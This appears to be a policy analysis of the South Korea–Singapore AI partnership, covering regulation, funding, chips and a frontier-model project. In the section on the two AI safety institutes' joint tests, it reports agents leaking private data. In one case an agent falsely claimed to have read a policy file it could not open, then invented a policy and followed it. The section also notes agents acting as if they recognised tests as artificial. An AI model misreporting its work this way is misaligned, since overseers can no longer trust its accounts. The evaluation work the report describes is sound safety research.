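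The company's South Korean paperwork would still be useful to the hotel group, which will want evidence that the tool is fair, but it might not cover the relevant kind of bias. Suppose the company has checked that its tool treats applicants equally regardless of sex or age. The hotel group then receives applications from 700 Chinese and 200 Malay Singaporeans. The tool recommends 210 of the Chinese applicants (30%) and 36 of the Malay applicants (18%).

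The hotel group would need to investigate this gap. The two groups may differ in experience, so the gap doesn't prove discrimination, but the tool may also score people lower for an accent that was rare in its training data. A company that had tested the tool only on applicants in South Korea would probably never have noticed this.

An MOU can't remove all these differences, because it can't change who is legally responsible. The two governments could agree on a common test report that covers the tool's purpose, its training data, its error rates for different groups and the role of human staff. Each country would then add its own questions. Singapore has already done something similar with the United States, by matching parts of AI Verify to an American government framework for managing AI risks. Officials could do the same for South Korea's high-impact rules without new legislation.

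### What the AI safety institutes have done together

The two countries' AI safety institutes (AISIs) have already run the same tests on AI agents. Both are public research bodies that study the risks of advanced AI, and neither licenses products. They first took part in a joint exercise with institutes from other countries, then tested agents with only each other. They published the results of the two-country tests in January 2026, six weeks before Lee's visit, in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

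An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email and databases. The institutes tested whether agents would leak private information during ordinary work, without anyone attacking them. In one task, an agent had to handle the paperwork for new and departing employees. The institutes set up realistic copies of the tools because agents in earlier tests had often behaved as though they knew the situation was artificial.

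Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times with each of three models, for a total of 330 runs per institute. A fourth model judged the results against yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the agent had disclosed a password in an email. At both institutes, staff checked 10% of the runs by hand and disagreed with the AI judge on 18% of the safety conditions.

| Model | Fully correct and safe in Singapore's runs | Fully correct and safe in South Korea's runs |
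|---|---|---|
| A, large and closed | 39.4% | 8.2% |
| B, large, with downloadable weights | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| C, small, with downloadable weights | 2.1% | 0% |

Agents could complete a task well and still act unsafely. In Singapore's runs, model A did everything asked of it 64 times, but broke at least one safety condition in 21 of those runs. In another case, an agent couldn't open the file with the company's rules on sharing data. It reported that it had read the file, then made up a policy and followed that instead.

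The institutes also found that a weak agent can look safer than it is, because an agent that fails to send an email, for example, can't leak anything in it. In South Korea's runs, model C met about 60% of the safety conditions that applied, but 82% of all the conditions never applied because the agent hadn't got far enough.

The models are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher. The gap between the two institutes' scores matters more to the governments' plans. Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but Singapore's score for model A was almost five times South Korea's. The institutes attribute the difference to their set-ups and to the software that connected the models to their tools.

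If regulators had required an agent to succeed in 30% of runs, model A would have passed in Singapore and failed in South Korea. The two countries will have to agree on the test environment as well as the questions before either can accept the other's results. In June 2026, the institutes published a fuller report with 12 tasks and five types of data leakage (Singapore AISI, 2026).

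## Why the two countries chose each other, and how large the effort is

The official case for the partnership is that each country has what the other lacks. According to the Yonhap report in New Kerala, South Korea is strong in semiconductors, data centres and AI for manufacturing, while Singapore has experience in governing AI and serves as a data hub for Southeast Asia. South Korean startups also hope to find foreign investors and set up regional headquarters in Singapore. Both countries have ageing populations, and both face much larger AI powers in the United States and China. The argument about finance is strong, but the others are weaker than they sound.

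### What each country brings

South Korea's greatest strength in AI is memory chips. AI processors work through data too fast for ordinary memory to keep up, so manufacturers stack memory chips and place them right beside the processor, a design called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK hynix leads the world HBM market, as President Lee told technology executives in July in his *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

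Yet chips play almost no part in the partnership with Singapore. None of the seven agreements is known to cover making or buying chips, and SK hynix doesn't need a venture fund in Singapore to sell memory to the American chip designer Nvidia. Chips matter indirectly, through tax revenue. South Korea's 2027 budget sets up a Future Fund that will spend extra tax revenue from the chip boom on new industries and regional development, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The science ministry will spend 8.3 trillion won from the fund, 박 (2026) reports in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*. If chip prices fell before 2030, South Korea would have less to spend on AI, and small programmes abroad would be easy to cut.

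Manufacturing is closer to what Lee wants to do with Singapore. South Korean startups can test their robots and inspection software in factories at home, then sell them abroad. But Singapore is small and land there is expensive, and many of the factories that might buy such products are elsewhere. Samsung, for example, makes a large share of its smartphones in Vietnam, and a South Korean startup could approach those factories through Samsung's head office without going through Singapore.

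Singapore is useful for reaching the region mainly because many multinational companies run their Southeast Asian business from there. A manager in a Singapore office can sometimes buy software for factories or branches in five countries. Balakrishnan said at the summit that more than 60 firms, including Google and Microsoft, had set up AI centres of excellence in Singapore. He also mentioned Elice Group, a South Korean company with AI operations there. These examples are good evidence that companies like Singapore as a base for AI teams, but they don't show that small South Korean firms go on to win customers in Jakarta or Bangkok.

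Those firms would still face separate rules in every country, because ASEAN has no single market for software or medical products. A company approved to sell its X-ray software in Singapore, which has only about six million people, has to apply again in Indonesia. South Korea and Singapore are among each other's ten largest trading partners, according to Reed Smith's *Strengthening regional ties*. But chips and fuel make up much of that trade, so the ranking is weak evidence of a market for AI startups.

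The strongest reason for South Korea to choose Singapore is that it is a financial centre with the foreign investors South Korea lacks. Singapore hosts more than a thousand variable capital companies (VCCs), along with the managers, lawyers and administrators who run them. South Korean state bodies are using it for more than K-VCC. For example, the Korea Development Bank has an investment MOU with Seviora.

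Lee based the partnership partly on the two countries' shared reliance on human capital instead of natural resources, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and South Korea expand AI partnership*. That reliance may also make them compete for engineers. If a KAIST graduate spends a year at NUS on an exchange and then takes a job with Google in Singapore, South Korea loses an engineer to Singapore while its government is paying for new AI colleges and scholarships to train more. Exchanges benefit both countries only if enough people return or keep working with colleagues at home.

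### Ageing populations

At 2024 birth rates, a woman would have an average of 0.75 children in South Korea and 0.97 in Singapore, both less than half of the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population steady without immigration. Balakrishnan named ageing populations and shrinking workforces as problems the two countries could address with AI. Jun (2026) reports in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* that the South Korean government also gives the country's shrinking working-age population as a reason for its largest AI and chip projects.

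The worker shortage is more urgent in South Korea. Nearly a third of the people living in Singapore are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and the government can admit more foreign workers when companies need them. South Korea has far fewer immigrants relative to its population. A South Korean factory owner may want a robot because nobody has applied for the job, while an owner in Singapore compares the robot's price with the cost of a migrant worker's wages and the government levy on hiring foreigners.

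Both governments want AI because their populations are ageing, but that doesn't explain why they chose each other. Japan is ageing too, has far more factories than Singapore and is much closer to South Korea. Of the seven agreements, only those on self-driving vehicles have an obvious link to the shortage of workers. None is known to cover care for older people.

### Room between the United States and China

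Analysts of South Korean foreign policy put more weight on China and the United States. Pacheco Pardo attributes Lee's interest in other middle powers (countries with some international influence that are not great powers) partly to China's aggressive behaviour and Donald Trump's "America First" policy. Earlier South Korean presidents also courted such countries, going back at least to Lee Myung-bak, who took office in 2008.

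President Lee wants South Korea to depend less on the United States while remaining its ally, according to Chanlett-Avery and Lee (2026) of the Asia Society. They call this a hedge against an unpredictable Trump administration and note that so far in 2026 he had visited China, Japan, Singapore, the Philippines, India and Vietnam. Singapore is one of many partners in this strategy, and losing any one of them would do it little damage.

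The partnership does little to make either country's AI less dependent on American technology. South Korea plans to build its most ambitious model on Nvidia chips, and Balakrishnan illustrated Singapore's success with Google and Microsoft. If Washington blocked exports of advanced AI chips, Singapore could not supply South Korea with replacements. K-VCC may increase sales for American companies, since many of the startups it supports will rent computing power and models from them.

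Middle powers have a better chance of influencing technical standards, where agreement among several countries can matter as much as size. *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that in June 2026 South Korea's standards agency signed an MOU on AI with its counterparts in Singapore, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. They signed it at the Shangri-La Hotel in Singapore, where Lee had announced the AI Alliance three months earlier. Despite the article's headline, the MOU is separate from that alliance.

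### Two other AI partnerships

Singapore can usefully compare the AI Alliance with the standards pact, which has named signatories with a clear job. A standard shared by all five countries in the pact would cover about 195 million people, compared with 58 million in South Korea and Singapore. But five agencies have to agree on every line, so South Korea and Singapore could finish a narrow standard, such as one for hospital software, sooner on their own and then offer it to the other three countries.

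South Korea's most valuable AI partnership is between two companies, SK hynix and Nvidia. Their deal is worth more than $500 billion and covers HBM and cooperation on large data centres, according to Yi (2026), in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain*. Nvidia needs the memory to build its processors, and SK hynix needs large orders to justify new factories, so both have a strong reason to continue even if relations between their governments get worse. The AI Alliance involves no comparable exchange, so a South Korean ministry could lose interest in it without leaving any factory idle.

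Draudt-Véjares (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Seoul is turning its diplomacy away from North Korea and towards "industrial networks and the geography of the compute economy". The argument is about Lee's summer tour, which began in San Francisco and continued to Brazil and Chile. Singapore fits the description of "industrial networks" better than "the geography of the compute economy", because it can connect South Korean companies with investors and customers, but the largest sources of chips and computing power are in the United States and South Korea.

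### South Korea's frontier model project

Balakrishnan told the summit in March that the two countries' advantage "does not necessarily lie in" building the largest or latest frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. He expected both countries to do better by using AI widely and responsibly. Seven months later, South Korea announced a state-backed project to build a frontier model.

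The South Korean government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in the project in return for shares. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 800 billion won of this is for training data and the rest for the 10,000 Nvidia chips in the science ministry's budget request. Participating companies must raise matching private money. The government might put everything into a new, dedicated company, but had not decided this in October. The project's aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which anyone can download and adapt.

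South Korea already had a less ambitious project, in which teams of companies have competed since 2025 for state support to build a national model with about 95% of the performance of the world's best. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage lead the three remaining teams. The government decided that it needed a second project after the American company Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which convinced officials that AI competition had entered a new phase. This frontier project did not exist when Balakrishnan spoke, so he was not criticising it. But he and his hosts already differed in emphasis, because they were aiming for 95% of the best models' performance rather than leaving large models to others.

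On 6 October, science minister Bae told a parliamentary audit that the plan was still at the "ideation" stage and that officials had not yet written up the minutes of some meetings, as 서 (2026) reports in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*. An opposition member had asked who decided to spend so much, and how. Less than two months later, the National Assembly passed a budget with 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and specialists to start the work. The difference from 4.7 trillion is probably due to rounding.

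The frontier project and Balakrishnan's approach could complement each other. Singapore's companies and agencies need good models to deploy, and they don't much mind who builds them. In November 2025, AISG released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Qwen, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A South Korean model of the same quality would give AISG an alternative from a country with which Singapore has a Strategic Partnership. In return, South Korean developers could learn how well their model handles Malay, Tamil and Singapore's mixture of languages.

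Lee also stresses the use of AI. In San Francisco he promised that South Korea would become the country that uses it "most rapidly and effectively", with factories, cities and logistics centres as a test bed. The science ministry's 2027 budget request included 250 billion won for AI for All, a service that would offer chatbots and AI agents to the whole population (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). South Korea wants to build and deploy large models, while Singapore puts most of its effort into deployment.

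The government is buying shares in the project so that the public can receive part of the profit. This gives the developers a reason to charge for the model or keep it closed, but to compete with free Chinese models, it has to be free as well or clearly better. If South Korea releases the model openly, developers in Singapore can build on it, but the state may earn little from its investment. If it sells access, Singaporean companies will compare the price with what American and Chinese companies offer.

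Quality matters even more. Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts South Korean companies will use the older national model once a frontier model is available. This reasoning applies more strongly to Singapore, because a bank in Seoul might accept a slightly weaker model out of patriotism or under government pressure, but a bank in Singapore has no reason to. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the South Korean government to say exactly what it is trying to achieve, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

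The two aims are compatible, but little connects them in practice. Published accounts of the frontier project describe no role for Singapore. The project will also compete with the joint research programme for the same ministry's attention and the same engineers. Its public funding, at 4.7 trillion won, is 94 times the joint programme's five-year budget. A South Korean professor who has to choose between the two will probably choose the frontier project for its chips, unless the ministry lets joint teams use some of them.

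### Comparing the sums

The table lists the alliance's two funded parts and four larger plans, from smallest to largest. Conversions to dollars are approximate.

| Plan | Amount | Period | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research programme | 50 billion won ($34 million) | Five years from 2027 | Planned public spending |
| K-VCC | $300 million | By 2030 | Fundraising target, public share unknown |
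| Singapore's national AI research plan | Over S$1 billion ($0.8 billion) | 2025 to 2030 | Public spending |
| Frontier model project | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) | From 2027 | Public investment in return for shares |
| Public Growth Fund | 150 trillion won ($113 billion) | Five years from late 2025 | State and private finance, only partly for AI |
| San Francisco agreements | $950 billion | Until about 2031 | Company agreements, almost entirely on chips |

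The Public Growth Fund is the South Korean government's main way of financing strategic industries, including AI, batteries and biotechnology. It provided more than 8 trillion won to AI companies up to November 2026 and plans to invest over 10 trillion won ($7.55 billion) in AI-related fields in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). At that pace, the fund would invest as much in about two weeks as K-VCC hopes to raise by 2030.

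The San Francisco figure, $950 billion, is the largest and the least comparable with the others. During Lee's visit in July 2026, SK Group announced agreements worth $750 billion to supply chips to Nvidia and other technology companies over five years. Samsung signed an MOU with the American chip company Broadcom for a partnership worth $200 billion through 2030. These two deals account for the whole total, so Naver's plan for $10 billion of AI data centres seems to be additional. Most of the total is what customers are expected to pay for chips. SK hynix will have to spend much of that income on factories, materials and wages, and it may receive less if customers need less memory than they expect. Singapore's S$1 billion, by contrast, is for research and training.

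The table also counts some money twice. When the frontier project pays Nvidia for 10,000 processors, Nvidia spends part of the money on memory for them, quite possibly from SK hynix. The same won would then appear both as South Korean public investment and in SK's sales. Adding up the table would therefore exaggerate total spending on AI, even if every plan succeeded.

Reported totals can differ even for a single plan. In June 2026 Lee presented "three megaprojects" for semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI (robots and other machines that use AI). The science ministry will spend 0.8 trillion won on its part in 2027, according to 박. Jun puts the whole government's proposal for that year at 21.3 trillion won. *South Korea AI investment* (Dina, 2026) gives a total of 1,350 trillion won over a decade, including 800 trillion from Samsung and SK hynix for memory chips. In San Francisco,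 Lee put the June plan at about 4,700 trillion won without explaining the difference. That figure is easily confused with the frontier project's 4.7 trillion won, which is a thousand times smaller.

The fairest comparison is between public budgets for the same year. 서 reports that the science ministry requested 9.4 trillion won for AI in 2027, or 57% of the whole government's AI spending, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion won. In an average year, the joint research programme would spend about 0.06% of that total. The SME ministry has not yet announced K-VCC's public share, but even if the state paid the full $300 million in a single year, it would be about 2.4% of the total.

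### Whether the fund challenges American and Chinese dominance

The governments of South Korea and Singapore have not presented the $300 million fund as a way to overtake the United States or China. New Kerala's headline says the fund is meant "to Challenge US-China Dominance", but the article claims only that the two countries could lead in niche areas. It says they are widely seen as distant followers of the United States and China.

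The fund would be far too small for that anyway. At the price the science ministry expects to pay, $300 million would buy about a thousand of Nvidia's new chips, a tenth of what the frontier project is getting. That project has more than ten times as much public money and aims only to compete with Chinese open models. K-VCC will also divide its money among many companies. If it and the funds it supports invested an average of $3 million per startup, they could back fewer than a hundred after fees.

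Supporters of the partnership can reply that a small fund may still matter if it brings contacts and customers. Suppose a startup in Ulsan sells software that predicts when pumps in chemical plants will fail. It raises $2 million from a venture fund that K-VCC supports. The fund's manager in Singapore knows the regional head of a chemical company and arranges a meeting, and the company tries the software in one plant in Malaysia. A year later, the chemical company pays $150,000 a year for each of its 12 plants in the region, or $1.8 million a year. An investor in Seoul could have supplied the $2 million but might not have been able to arrange the meeting.

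That is the best argument for K-VCC, and it holds even if the fund falls short of $300 million. But the fund would have to find well-connected managers, and NIPA and Singapore's Economic Development Board already arrange introductions without taking shares. The SME ministry could support its case by publishing how many of the fund's startups win their first customer in Southeast Asia, and how many of those customers come through an investor.

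Outside commentators see promise in the wider relationship. The Diplomat considers the two countries "well positioned to create meaningful synergies" that would benefit the Indo-Pacific. *Singapore–South Korea Strategic Partnership* (2025), from the Singaporean international studies school RSIS, recommends involving the whole of both societies, not just their governments. An active AI Alliance of companies and universities would be a good way to do that.
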